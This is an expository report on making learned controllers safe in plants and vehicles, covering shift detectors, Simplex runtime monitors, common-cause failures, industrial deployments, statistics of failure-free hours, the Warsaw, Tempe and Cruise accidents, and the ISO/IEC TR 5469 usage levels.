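
In a driving test in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025), two learned monitors improved safety no more than one that raised alarms at random. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) tested detectors on natural differences between collections of satellite images. Most took a few milliseconds or less per image, but they separated familiar from unfamiliar images only moderately well, and many had high false-positive rates.

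A harder test also includes images that look different from the training data but still show familiar objects, and requires the detector to accept them. Researchers often report AUROC, the probability that a detector rates a random unfamiliar input as more unusual than a random normal one. Guessing gives 50%, and a lower score means that the detector tended to rate normal images as more unusual than unfamiliar ones. *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) reports results of this kind in which one detector scored between 50% and 70%, depending on the images, and another between 34% and 68%.

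Chemical plants also change in harmless ways. *Product-Aware Deep Autoencoders for Robust Process Monitoring in Multi-Product Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) uses the Tennessee Eastman Process, a standard simulation of a chemical plant. The simulated plant can make two products in equal amounts or in a 90:10 ratio, and its normal flows, pressures and temperatures differ between these modes. A monitor trained on one mode may raise alarms throughout the other, while alarm limits wide enough for both may hide real faults.

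On the same simulated plant, the detector in *Spatiotemporal Graph Neural Networks for Fault Detection and Structural Learning* (2026) had an average AUROC of about 77% across 20 faults. Most other studies leave out three of these faults because researchers widely regard them as undetectable, which raises their averages. Each window the detector used held 50 samples, or two and a half hours of data at the simulation's usual rate of one sample every three minutes.

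Many plant studies also report a "fault detection rate", which *Nonlinear Principal Component Analysis with Random Bernoulli Features for Process Monitoring* (2025) defines as the percentage of faulty samples that the monitor flags. This differs from the percentage of faults that it detects. If a fault lasts for 100 samples taken three minutes apart and the monitor flags only the last 60, the rate is 60%, although the monitor did detect the fault two hours after it began.

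*Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) reports detection, delay and false alarms together, but for text classifiers rather than machinery. The monitor compares a model's latest 100 scores with a reference sample and raises an alarm if their distributions differ too much. It detected 86.8% of the shifts, with an average delay of 39.7 steps. On varied real traffic, false alarms were 5.4 times as frequent unless the monitor was recalibrated on representative data. A delay of 40 steps would be 40 seconds at one reading a second, but two hours at one reading every three minutes. Such a monitor can detect a lasting change, but it is not designed to catch a single dangerous output.

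*Monitor and Recover* (2025) argues that stopping whenever an input looks unfamiliar makes a system too cautious for practical use. It recommends monitoring safety properties directly, as the decision module in a Simplex design does.

### Simplex designs on real machines

A Simplex proof assumes that the decision module switches in time, and engineers have to measure whether it does. Nesti and colleagues measured this for a pendulum kept upright by a motor and a rover driving along a corridor.

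The pendulum's monitor runs every 2 milliseconds and calculates an instability index, xᵀPx, from the angles and speeds. It switches to the safe controller when the index reaches 1 and returns control to the neural network when the index falls below 0.1. When someone pushed the pendulum hard, the monitor switched to the safe controller, which steadied the pendulum.

Each control cycle lasts 4 milliseconds. In 10,000 measurements, the network took at most 3.976 milliseconds to receive the pendulum's state and return a command, which left a margin of 0.6% of the cycle. Measurements alone cannot rule out a longer delay. To save computing time, Nesti and colleagues replaced the one-step prediction that a strict guarantee requires with a cautious estimate of the states from which the safe controller can recover.

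The rover measures distances with a laser scanner (LiDAR) ten times a second. As it approaches an obstacle, the monitor limits its speed to 1.5 and then 1 metre per second, then stops it. When someone threw a box in front of the rover, the monitor sent a stop command within one scan period of 100 milliseconds. At its top speed of about 3 metres per second, the rover would travel 30 centimetres in that time before it began to brake.

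Nesti and colleagues made the zones at the rover's sides smaller because larger ones would have caused many false stops in a corridor two metres wide. They considered this safe because the network normally cannot command more than 1 metre per second. But that argument relies on the component that the design treats as untrustworthy, and a simulated attack in the same study raised the limit to 2 metres per second. The zones slowed the rover during the attack, and it still completed the course. These demonstrations covered only a few situations, so they provide no miss or false-alarm rates.

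### Synergistic Simplex

*Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan et al., 2026) builds on an earlier design, Perception Simplex, and aims to reduce unnecessary stops. In Perception Simplex, a conventional LiDAR program brakes the car if the learned system misses an obstacle. The program provably detects any obstacle at least kx + b tall, where x is the obstacle's distance and k and b depend on the equipment. However, it has no lane information, so it may also brake for an object in the next lane.

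In the new design, the program also uses the learned system's lane estimates. It brakes for an obstacle in the car's own lane but only releases the throttle for one in an adjacent lane. Bansal and colleagues tested this in simulation, making the learned system miss a stationary obstacle.

| Design | Collisions with an obstacle in the car's lane | Routes completed with an obstacle in the next lane |
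|---|---|---|
| Learned system alone | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Perception Simplex | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Synergistic Simplex | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

The lane estimates prevented most of the unnecessary stops. Ten runs without a collision are too few to establish safety, since the collision rate could still be as high as 26% (at 95% confidence). The case for safety therefore depends on the proof, which assumes working sensors and stationary obstacles.

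When the obstacle was in the car's own lane, both Simplex designs stopped the car and ended the run. In a separate simulator, the safety program could also send the obstacle's position to the learned system's planner, which could then try to steer around it. The car completed 29 of 39 routes.

The proof covers only failures of the learned obstacle detector. If lane detection also fails, Synergistic Simplex gives less protection than the older Perception Simplex. Let f₁ be the probability that a lane fault causes a system failure by itself, f₂ the probability that a missed obstacle does so if nothing intervenes, and f₃ the probability that the lane fault misleads the safety program. When both faults occur, the probability of a system failure is f₁ with Perception Simplex and f₁ + f₂f₃(1 − f₁) with Synergistic Simplex. For example, if f₁ = 0.1, f₂ = 0.8 and f₃ = 0.5, the probability is 10%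 with Perception Simplex, 46% with Synergistic Simplex and 82% with the learned system alone.

The two faults may well occur together, because in the tested car one network computes both the lanes and the obstacles from the same camera and LiDAR data. Bansal and colleagues treat the two functions as independent because neither uses the other's output, but a dirty lens could disrupt both. They prove that the safety program must not use the output of any learned stage that feeds the obstacle detector, since a fault in that stage could cause the detector to miss an obstacle and also stop the safety program from reacting.

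### When the monitor fails with the model

A monitor can miss far more dangerous errors when it shares a cause of failure with the model it checks. Suppose a monitor misses 0.1% of dangerous errors under ordinary conditions, which would meet the target of 10⁻⁶ per hour. Suppose also that 5% of the model's dangerous errors come from a sensor fault that disables the monitor too. The total miss rate is then 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001 = 5.1%, and undetected errors are about 50 times more frequent than the target allows. A better detection algorithm cannot bring the miss rate below 5%, because the monitor still depends on the faulty sensor.

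The rover has this weakness because its network and its monitor use the same LiDAR distances. If the laser passes through a glass door, neither may react to the door. In the reactor, a blocked pressure line could make the temperature estimate too low while the pressure signal stays within its normal range. An input monitor that uses the same signal might then not raise an alarm.

A monitor that uses the model's internal signals can fail for the same reason as the model. In Dario and colleagues' test with the heaviest image noise, the model was wrong on 82% of the images, and the internal-signal monitor caught only 6% of those errors. The appearance monitor, which does not use the model, rejected every image.

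A monitor that relies on a network's internal signals can miss unfamiliar inputs if the training data never required the network to tell them apart from familiar ones. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a network on images of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested whether a detector based on its internal signals could recognise dogs as unfamiliar. The AUROC was 53.7%, barely better than guessing, because the network had never needed to distinguish cats from dogs and produced similar signals for both. Confidence is no more reliable, because a model can be confident about an unfamiliar input and unsure about a familiar but ambiguous one. Li and colleagues found that larger models and more data did not solve the problem.

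A monitor written by a separate team can still fail on the same inputs as the system it checks, which limits how much the separation helps. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson found that programs written independently to the same specification failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have by chance. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes how Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI coding agents, which also often failed together. According to *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020), diverse designs can bring significant gains, but these are usually much smaller than they would be if the designs failed independently.

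A separate sensor removes some of the shared causes of failure. The probe in the reactor's interlock does not depend on the pressure line or on the estimator's training data, so it can still trigger a shutdown when the estimate is too low. *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020) notes that IEC 61508 requires sufficient independence between a learned component and its monitor.

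Even different kinds of sensor can fail together. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) warns that they may work poorly in the same situations or rely on a common external system, such as GPS. In the reactor, one power failure could disable both the estimator and the probe, so the feed valve should close by itself when it loses power, and the cooling needs its own backup power supply.

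*TRIM* (2026) notes that installing extra sensors only for monitoring is not always cost-effective in production vehicles. In a reactor, however, one additional probe costs very little compared with a burst vessel.

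## Trials, operation and accidents

Tests on benchmarks and laboratory machines can show how a design fails, but not how it performs over years in a working plant. Industrial evidence comes from prototypes that are tested without controlling a plant, trials in which a system runs real equipment for a limited period, and routine operation as part of normal production. The learned controllers that Yokogawa and Google have put into operation are neuro-symbolic only in the loose sense that ordinary code keeps a learned model within limits.

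### Detecting abnormal events: prototypes

A detector that combines a neural network with logical rules could detect an abnormal event in a plant and identify its cause. *On Neuro-Symbolic AI for Abnormal Event Detection in Process Safety* (Amblard, Russo and Sin, 2025) reviews four such designs, all from outside the process industries.

The design for power grids uses a neural network to classify voltage waveforms by fault type. When confidence is too low to pick one type, hand-written rules choose between the candidates. The design for cars looks for anomalies in sensor traces, then suggests a root cause using a knowledge graph, a map of parts and faults and the links between them. If the graph lacks the necessary information, a mechanic diagnoses the fault and adds it to the graph. A design for embedded systems is trained to reconstruct normal signals, with logical constraints added to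 the training loss as a penalty. It reports any signal it cannot reconstruct. The fourth design monitors bearing vibrations and describes each fault by the order in which certain deviations appear.

The rules in these designs guarantee little. In the grid design, they act only when the network's confidence is low, so they cannot correct a high-confidence mistake. In the design for embedded systems, they are only soft constraints.

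Amblard and colleagues present a research plan for chemical plants, but no results. They propose to collect knowledge about a plant's reactions and layout, write examples of normal and abnormal behaviour in logic, and have software learn rules that distinguish the two. They recommend starting with single components and simulated data, because real plants are complex and their historical records are hard to obtain and often incomplete.

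Some companies describe the approach with more confidence. In AI Magazine (2026), an executive presents a framework from Hitachi that uses formal logic as a "safety harness" around the decisions of generative models, but gives no results. Vanderbilt University's research project page, *Assured Neuro Symbolic Components and Systems (ANSCS)*, is more cautious. It says neuro-symbolic systems should improve safety and make verification easier, but notes a lack of "convincing, scaled examples".

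### A warning system for hydrogen leaks: prototype

Hydrogen can burn in air at concentrations from 4% to 75% and ignites very easily, so a leak in the enclosed space around a ship's tank connection is dangerous. Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (2026), in *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces*, designed a learned warning system for such leaks and kept it separate from the emergency shutdown.

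When the hydrogen sensors read more than 4%, a conventional logic unit with no AI carries out the shutdown by closing the valves and stopping the pumps. Shutdowns are costly and disruptive, so the learned system is meant to warn operators early enough to avoid them. Seven neural networks estimate the leak rate from the first ten seconds of readings, and the system averages their estimates. A Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives a range with each prediction, then forecasts the hydrogen concentration throughout the space.

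Hand-written rules check for missing, wrongly formatted or frozen sensor readings, and a separate monitor flags inputs unlike the training data. If the forecast approaches 4%, the system recommends measures such as slower fuelling or more ventilation, and the operator decides whether to take them. Because the AI only advises, Flehmig and colleagues place it in the least critical usage level of the technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469.

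They tested the two models offline, on 22 experiments and 10 computer simulations of hydrogen releases in an open-ended channel 5.8 metres long. When they supplied the true leak rate, the forecast concentration was wrong by an average of 1.8 percentage points. When the system used its own estimate of the leak rate, as it would have to on a ship, the average error rose to 2.5 points, which is large compared with a shutdown limit of 4%. With an error of that size, a forecast of 3% could mean a true concentration as low as 0.5% or as high as 5.5%. However, the test data included concentrations of up to 31%, so errors near the limit may be smaller than the average.

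The Gaussian process overestimated its uncertainty. Its 95% ranges contained 99% of the measured values but were 12.8 percentage points wide on average, which makes it hard for an operator to tell whether the concentration will pass 4%. The leak-rate estimate is also fixed after ten seconds, so the forecast will probably be too low if a leak widens later.

None of these errors can stop the shutdown system from acting. However, the learned system uses copies of the shutdown system's sensor readings, so a faulty sensor could give both wrong readings. The models would also need retraining before use on a ship, where the space around the tank connection is likely to contain fans and obstructions that the channel did not have.

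### A distillation column in Japan: from trial to routine operation

ENEOS Materials makes butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber, at a plant in Yokkaichi. A distillation column separates the butadiene from substances with similar boiling points. Operators used to adjust two of the column's valves by hand about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid level steady while using as much waste heat as possible. Ordinary automatic control had not done this well, partly because rain and changes in air temperature disturbed the column.

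The automation company Yokogawa trained a controller for these valves in a simulator of the plant, using reinforcement learning, which improves a controller by trial and error. Engineers then compared the controller's behaviour with past and live plant data. For six months, operators reviewed its recommendations and typed in the ones they accepted, according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*. The controller operated the valves directly only after that.

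It runs within rule-based limits, and the plant's existing alarms, interlocks and emergency shutdown remain active. Operators can switch it off and return to the ordinary control system, but they then have to adjust these two valves by hand again. The fallback therefore depends on operators still knowing how to do this after years of automatic control.

The first trial ran for 35 days, or 840 hours, from 17 January to 21 February 2022. Yokogawa (2022) reported that the column made only products that met the specification, with basically no human intervention. But in an interview on Yokogawa's website, a plant employee recalled operators phoning several times to ask whether they could stop the AI, because it was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of.

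After nearly a year of further testing, ENEOS Materials formally adopted the controller in March 2023. Yokogawa (2023) reported that it had coped with seasonal temperature changes of about 40 °C and used 40% less steam than manual control. This figure covers only the steam previously used to maintain the liquid level, not the whole plant's steam use. Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine* reports that the controller keeps the level within 5% of its target, and that plant staff would like to narrow this to about 2%.

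By 2026, the controller had been in use for more than four years without "model-related problems", according to an ENEOS manager quoted by Control Global. All these results are company claims, and Yokogawa sponsored the Control Global article. The companies describe energy savings and product quality in some detail but give no figures for how often the rule-based limits corrected the controller or an interlock acted. Those figures would be more informative about safety.

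### Cooling at Google: operation and later trials

Google's data centres need constant cooling because overheating could damage the servers or shut them down. In 2016, Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind built a learned system that recommended cooling settings to the operators. Gamble and Gao (2018) announced in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* that a new version was controlling the cooling directly in several data centres.

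Every five minutes, neural networks in the cloud receive readings from thousands of sensors and predict the effects of many possible actions. The system discards low-confidence actions and checks the best remaining one against a list of constraints the operators wrote. The data centre's local control system then checks the action against its own constraints before carrying it out. If the AI violates a constraint, control automatically passes to a neutral state. Operators can also take over at any time, and conventional rules then run the cooling.

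Gamble and Gao reported that the energy saving grew from 12% to around 30% over nine months. They had deliberately kept the AI within a narrow range of operation, which reduced the savings. These are company figures, and Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) warns that reported savings from AI cooling are not always comparable and may be a poor guide to what another operator would achieve.

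#### Trials in two commercial buildings

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) shows much more clearly how the constraints worked. It describes a later project, in partnership with the equipment maker Trane, that adapted the method for the cooling plants of a university and a commercial building. Each trial lasted three months. The AI and Trane's rule-based controller ran the plant on alternate days so that both faced similar weather.

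The AI had to respect 59 constraints on its actions and 24 on future sensor readings. It could guarantee the constraints on actions, because software simply removed any forbidden action from the list of candidates. The constraints on future readings depended on how the building would respond, so the AI had to predict whether an action would break them. For each action, an ensemble of neural networks gave a mean prediction μ and a spread σ, and the software discarded the action unless

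μ + ασ ≤ u

where u is the limit and α sets the degree of caution. Suppose the chilled water must stay at or below 7.2 °C, the networks predict a maximum of 7.0 °C with a spread of 0.4 °C, and α is 1. The sum is 7.4 °C, so the software discards the action.

This check works only if the prediction is accurate enough. Luo and colleagues could not guarantee that future readings would stay within the limits, and the AI sometimes broke them, at about the same rate as Trane's controller. Proofs about behaviour over time have the same weakness because they also depend on a model of the plant.

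A more basic early fault was that the networks often ignored the proposed action and predicted the future from the plant's current state alone. They had been trained on records in which Trane's controller always made the same choices in the same conditions and many settings never changed. They scored well on this old data but could not compare one action with another. The team exposed the fault by changing one setting at a time and checking whether the predicted energy use changed as an engineer would expect.

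Writing the rules was difficult too. Facility managers could easily recognise a violation, but they had never had to list every constraint in mathematical form. Some combinations of constraints left no permitted action, so engineers had to work out which constraints were necessary. Some limits were so tight that both controllers broke them. Temperature readings also drifted over time, then jumped when somebody recalibrated the sensors.

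The AI cut energy use by 9% at one site and 13% at the other. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) treats these results as two field experiments, not evidence of a lasting rollout. It also does not count Google's data-centre system as confirmed reinforcement learning, because no public primary source establishes that the controller learns that way.

### What failure-free hours can prove

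Four years without a problem sounds reassuring, but it can support only a modest claim about safety. Suppose dangerous failures happen independently at a constant rate of λ per hour. The probability of running for T hours without one is then

e^(−λT)

To support a failure rate below 10⁻⁶ per hour with 95% confidence, the failure-free record must be long enough that a system with exactly that rate would have at most a 5% chance of achieving it. Setting e^(−λT) = 0.05 with λ = 10⁻⁶ per hour gives T = ln(20)/10⁻⁶, or about 3 million hours, the figure for the least strict end of SIL 2.

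A shorter record cannot distinguish good systems from bad ones. A system that fails once in a million hours has a 97% chance of running for four years without a failure, and one that fails ten times as often still has a 70% chance. The table shows what the record at Yokkaichi could support if the controller had run continuously and nothing had changed.

| Hours without a dangerous failure | Highest failure rate consistent with them, at 95% confidence | Average time between failures at that rate |
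|---|---|---|
| 840 (the 35-day trial) | 3.6 × 10⁻³ per hour | 12 days |
| 35,000 (four years) | 8.5 × 10⁻⁵ per hour | 16 months |
| 300,000 (34 years) | 10⁻⁵ per hour | 11 years |
| 3 million (342 years) | 10⁻⁶ per hour | 114 years |

Four years is therefore too short to demonstrate even the least strict failure rate in SIL 1, which takes about 34 years without a dangerous failure. One dangerous failure increases the record needed to show a rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour from 3 million hours to about 4.7 million.

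A firm could collect operating hours faster by combining the records of many plants. A hundred plants would reach 3 million hours in about three and a half years. But the calculation assumes that they all have the same failure rate, and a controller that is safe on one column may be dangerous on another with different equipment or feedstock.

The same assumption is also a problem within a single plant. Yokogawa announced in 2023 that the same model could stay in use after modifications to the plant, but later reported that a new version had started in April 2022. If so, the 840-hour first trial used a different model from the one that ran in the years that followed. The system in the commercial buildings retrained its networks every day, so no version had a record longer than 24 hours. Engineers could instead test the whole retraining procedure, but they would then have to argue that it cannot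 produce a bad version the next time it runs.

Routine operation also provides less evidence of reliability than operation under difficult conditions. Suppose the main danger at a plant is a sudden loss of cooling, which happens once a year. Four years of operation then include only four relevant tests. If the controller passes all four, its probability of failing the next one could still be as high as 53% at 95% confidence, because 0.47⁴ is about 0.05.

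A clean record also reflects the whole system, not just the learned model. If a rule-based limit corrects a dangerous command, or an operator takes over in time, no accident occurs and the hours still look failure-free. Such a record is good evidence for keeping the limit and the operator, so it would be a mistake to use it to argue for removing them.

### Warsaw 1993: when "on the ground" was false

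Accident investigations can show how protective rules fail, which a record without accidents cannot. The accidents at Warsaw, Tempe and San Francisco involved vehicles, so they can't be used to estimate how often learned controllers fail in plants. But all three vehicles followed rules that depended on symbols, and in each case a symbol did not match the actual conditions.

On 14 September 1993, a Lufthansa Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw on a wet runway in changing winds. An aircraft must not reverse its engines' thrust in flight or raise its ground spoilers, the panels that push it down onto its wheels. The A320's software therefore allowed both only on the ground. For the spoilers, "on the ground" meant both main landing legs carried enough weight or the wheels were turning fast enough. Reverse thrust required weight on both legs.

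The crew expected a crosswind and landed on the right wheels first. The left landing gear touched down about nine seconds later, and the wheels did not spin up in time because they were sliding on the water. The software therefore treated the aircraft as airborne while it covered more than 700 metres of runway. The aircraft then ran off the end and hit an embankment, and two people died.

The official Polish report attributed the accident mainly to the crew's decisions in the changing wind and listed the design of the braking system as a factor. Of the four links in the chain behind a safety guarantee, grounding was the one that failed. The software correctly enforced a sensible rule against spoilers in flight, but the measurements it used to determine whether the aircraft was "on the ground" gave the wrong result in an unusual landing. The A320's logic was conventional code, so this kind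 of failure can occur without a learned model.

### Tempe 2018: a pedestrian the rules did not expect

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an automated Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, outside a crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board's official report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs what the car's software did.

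The software used radar, cameras and lidar to detect objects and classify each one as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other". Such classifiers are normally learned from data. The software then used rules to predict each object's path from its class and earlier positions. For example, it predicted that a vehicle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane. It treated any object classed as "other" as stationary. Whenever an object's class changed, the software discarded the object's earlier positions, so it could no longer detect that the object was moving.

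| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path | Car's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | None |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Plans to steer around it |
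| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Detects an emergency but holds back the brakes |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Sounds an alarm and plans to slow gradually |

Between 3.8 and 2.7 seconds before impact, the class switched several more times between "vehicle" and "other". The software never classified the woman as a pedestrian. According to the NTSB, its design did not account for people crossing the road away from crosswalks.

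The car could have stopped in time if its software had made the right prediction a little earlier. Uber limited automatic braking to 7 m/s² and restricted how quickly it could build up. At 44 mph (71 km/h), the car needed about 42 metres to stop within these limits. The NTSB's speed data imply that it was about 48 metres from the point of impact 2.5 seconds before the crash, when the software expected the "bicycle" to continue along the next lane. When the software recognised the emergency 1.3 seconds later, about 22 metres remained.

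A further rule then delayed the response. Uber's engineers worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently, so they made the software wait for one second in an emergency while it checked the hazard or the human operator took over. During that second, the software gave the operator no warning, and the car covered about 19 of its remaining 22 metres. After the delay, the software would brake fully only if this could prevent the collision altogether. It no longer could, so the software planned only a gradual slowdown. The car was travelling at 39 mph (63 km/h) just before impact.

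Uber had also switched off the emergency braking system Volvo had built into the car. The main remaining protection was the human operator, who was looking at her phone. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate safety culture as a contributing factor.

The accident began with a failure of grounding, made worse by rules that left out a common human behaviour. Enforcement then failed because, even after the software had determined that the object was in the car's path, its own rules held back the brakes and no independent braking system was switched on. The equivalent in a process plant would be running with the interlock disabled and relying on an operator to watch the screen. After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its class changes and to brake hard even when a collision is unavoidable. It also made Volvo's emergency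 braking available again.

### San Francisco 2023: a fallback that caused harm

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her, ran over her and stopped. It then drove on with her trapped underneath. Cruise commissioned a report from a law firm and a technical report from the consultancy Exponent. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines them into a single timeline.

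The taxi had tracked the woman as she walked through its lane and stopped in the next one. It kept accelerating while she was in its lane because a learned model predicted that she would be gone before it arrived. Almost five seconds before the taxi hit her, its predicted paths for her and the other car were consistent with a collision between them. But the software did not consider collisions between other road users, so the taxi did not slow down. It hit her at 18.6 mph (30 km/h). Exponent found that the taxi could still have avoided hitting her if it had braked as soon as she re-entered its lane, about 0.8 seconds before the impact.

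The most serious error came after the taxi had stopped. Its collision detector wrongly reported a side impact. The software was designed to pull over out of traffic after some collisions, to reach what the industry calls a minimal risk condition. The taxi started this manoeuvre about a twentieth of a second after stopping, before Cruise's remote staff had connected to it, and dragged the woman about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 mph (12 km/h).

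A side camera could see her legs throughout, but the software did not recognise them as a person. The vehicle eventually stopped because a check detected that a wheel was slipping. The check was not designed to detect a trapped person, but without it the vehicle might have dragged her for up to 100 feet.

The symbol "side impact" was wrong, and the fallback it triggered was not a safe state for a car with a person underneath. The fallback also relied on the perception system that had just lost track of her, so the same failure contributed to the collision and led to the wrong response. Exponent identified no hardware or software fault, which means the system was working as its engineers had designed it.

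California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later. Cruise said the regulator's reasons included the company's failure to disclose the dragging at a meeting the morning after the crash. Operating records, including claims of years without a problem, are only as reliable as the firm that reports them.

Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles. It told NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, that the updated version would have kept the taxi stationary in the same situation. Staying still can also be dangerous, for example if a collision leaves a car on a railway crossing. Koopman argues that once a car has probably struck a person and lost track of them, it should not move again without at least a decision from remote staff.

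## What standards, law and official guidance require

A firm that wants to put a learned controller into a plant has to convince assessors, insurers and regulators as well as its own engineers. The documents these people use differ in force. A technical report from ISO or IEC, two international standards bodies, only gives information. A technical specification can contain requirements, but committees use this form when a subject is not yet mature enough for a full standard. An International Standard contains requirements that a firm must meet only if it claims compliance. The foreword to IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), a draft of the new IEC 61508, describes all IEC publications as recommendations. They become binding when a contract, a licence or a law refers to them.

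In the European Union, if the European Commission lists a standard as "harmonised" with a law, authorities presume that a firm that follows it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. IEC 61508 does not have this status under any EU directive, according to the consultancy Gofore's *Understanding IEC 61508* (2025), although firms use it widely.

### Usage levels and technology classes

The most detailed of these documents on AI in safety functions, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2024), known as TR 5469, is only a technical report. The Bureau of Indian Standards adopted it unchanged. The report covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect AI-controlled equipment, and AI tools that help engineers develop safety functions. It does not cover inherently safe design, such as replacing a reactive chemical with a milder one.

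TR 5469 sorts each use of AI by its role in the system, called the usage level. The reactor examples in the table do not come from TR 5469.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example in the reactor |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of a safety system, with automatic decisions possible | Learned temperature estimator triggers the shutdown |
| A2 | Part of a safety system, without automatic decisions | Learned diagnostic tells staff that a probe may be drifting |
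| B1 | Used only in development, for a function that can decide automatically | Language model writes the shutdown code |
| B2 | Used only in development, for a function that cannot decide automatically | Language model writes code for a safety display that an operator reads |
| C | Outside the safety function, but can affect it indirectly | Learned feed controller changes how often the shutdown has to act |
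| D | Outside the safety function, with no effect on it | Learned model on an isolated computer forecasts energy use |

The report also sorts the technology itself into three classes. Engineers can develop and review class I technology using existing safety standards. For class II, those standards are not enough, but engineers can identify additional methods that achieve the necessary risk reduction. For class III, no such methods are known. *Assurance in a connected world*, a set of slides from the British Institution of Engineering and Technology (IET), concludes that the safety of a class III system has to come from outside the AI.

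| Usage level | Class I | Class II | Class III |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 to C | Existing standards | Existing principles plus additional requirements | No sufficient methods known in January 2024 |
| D | Existing standards | Existing standards | Existing standards |

The Bureau of Indian Standards presents this scheme as an example, so an assessor may use another. A footnote to the table restricts learning to development at levels A1 to C and allows learning in operation only at level D. The controller in the commercial cooling trials retrained every day, so it would probably not qualify for level C unless engineers approved each new version before use.

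The classes apply to individual elements, so one product can contain elements from several classes. The software libraries that carry out a network's arithmetic are in class I because engineers can review them like any other code. The trained network that runs on them is more likely to be in class II or III.

Choosing between those two is a matter of judgement, and TR 5469 offers some guidance. Where science explains how a system's inputs determine its output, a model can be transparent and reasonably complete, and engineers can show that it meets safety requirements. In the reactor, one such model uses the coolant's flow and temperature rise to calculate how much heat the jacket removes. A network that finds its own pattern in a hundred signals lacks that scientific explanation, and its developers would have to show that additional methods make up for this.

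### Classifying the reactor

The learned feed controller belongs at level C because a poor feed rate can overheat the mixture and make the shutdown necessary. The report's example of level C is an AI technique that changes the demand on a safety system. Running the controller on a separate computer does not change its level, because its commands still reach the valve.

| Component | Usage level | Likely class |
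|---|---|---|
| Learned feed controller | C | II or III |
| Learned estimator that informs only the feed controller | C | II or III |
| Learned estimator that supplies a rule checker in the safety function | A1 | II or III |
| Hand-written rule checker | A1 if it counts as AI | I |
| Separate shutdown with its own probe | None, since it contains no AI | Not applicable |

TR 5469 defines an AI model broadly, as a physical, mathematical or logical representation of a system or process, so a rule checker with a heat-balance equation might count as AI. Whether or not it does, engineers can build and review it under existing standards.

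If the firm relies on the checker for safety and the checker gets its temperature reading from the learned estimator, the estimator becomes part of the safety function and moves from level C to A1. Adding a rule can therefore tighten the requirements on a learned model. The firm can avoid this by giving the checker a conventional temperature probe.

Level D requires both segregation and control of the AI's behaviour. A verified checker with its own probe could provide part of that control by preventing the feed controller from creating extra demands on the shutdown. This is probably the most valuable use of a formal constraint under the scheme, because it can move the network to a less critical usage level, although the network stays in the same class. The designers of the hydrogen-leak warning system chose level D because their AI only advises, but its warnings are meant to reduce the number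 of shutdowns, which fits the example for level C.

A firm that can't show that its controller is in class II can also assume that the controller issues dangerous commands all the time. Suppose the tolerable rate of vessel bursts is 10⁻⁷ per hour, or once in 10 million hours. If dangerous commands occurred at 10⁻⁵ per hour, the lowest rate that IEC 61511 lets a firm assume for ordinary control equipment, the shutdown could fail on one demand in 100, which a SIL 2 function achieves. If they occurred all the time, the shutdown's own dangerous failure rate could be no more than 10⁻⁷ per hour, which requires SIL 3. The firm would have to pay for a better shutdown system, but it would no longer have to argue about how often the network is wrong.

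### Monitors and limits in TR 5469

Clause 10.2 of the report describes three ways to build a safer system around a learned model. A monitor can switch to a simple backup, a supervisor can restrict the model to safe actions, or several learned models can vote. Engineers may combine these or use one alone.

Under clause 10.2.2, the monitor may be a learned model, but its designers then have to justify its independence from the model it monitors. They also have to consider which faults it must detect, how those faults appear in operation, how well competing monitors perform, and how the system should respond to an alarm. That response can create a new hazard.

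The clause warns that simple limits on inputs are unlikely to reveal gaps in the training data, particularly when there are many inputs. For example, suppose the training data for the temperature estimator contain pressures from 1 to 6 bar and coolant flows from 10 to 50 litres a minute, but high pressure occurs only with high flow. A coolant blockage could produce a reading of 6 bar and 10 litres a minute, which is within both limits although the training data contain nothing like it.

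Limits on outputs can catch errors on familiar and unfamiliar inputs. For a plant that responds slowly, the monitor must also confirm that the backup can still reach a safe state without breaking a constraint on the way. Engineers can also use the network's confidence as a signal, but they have to calibrate it against measured errors first.

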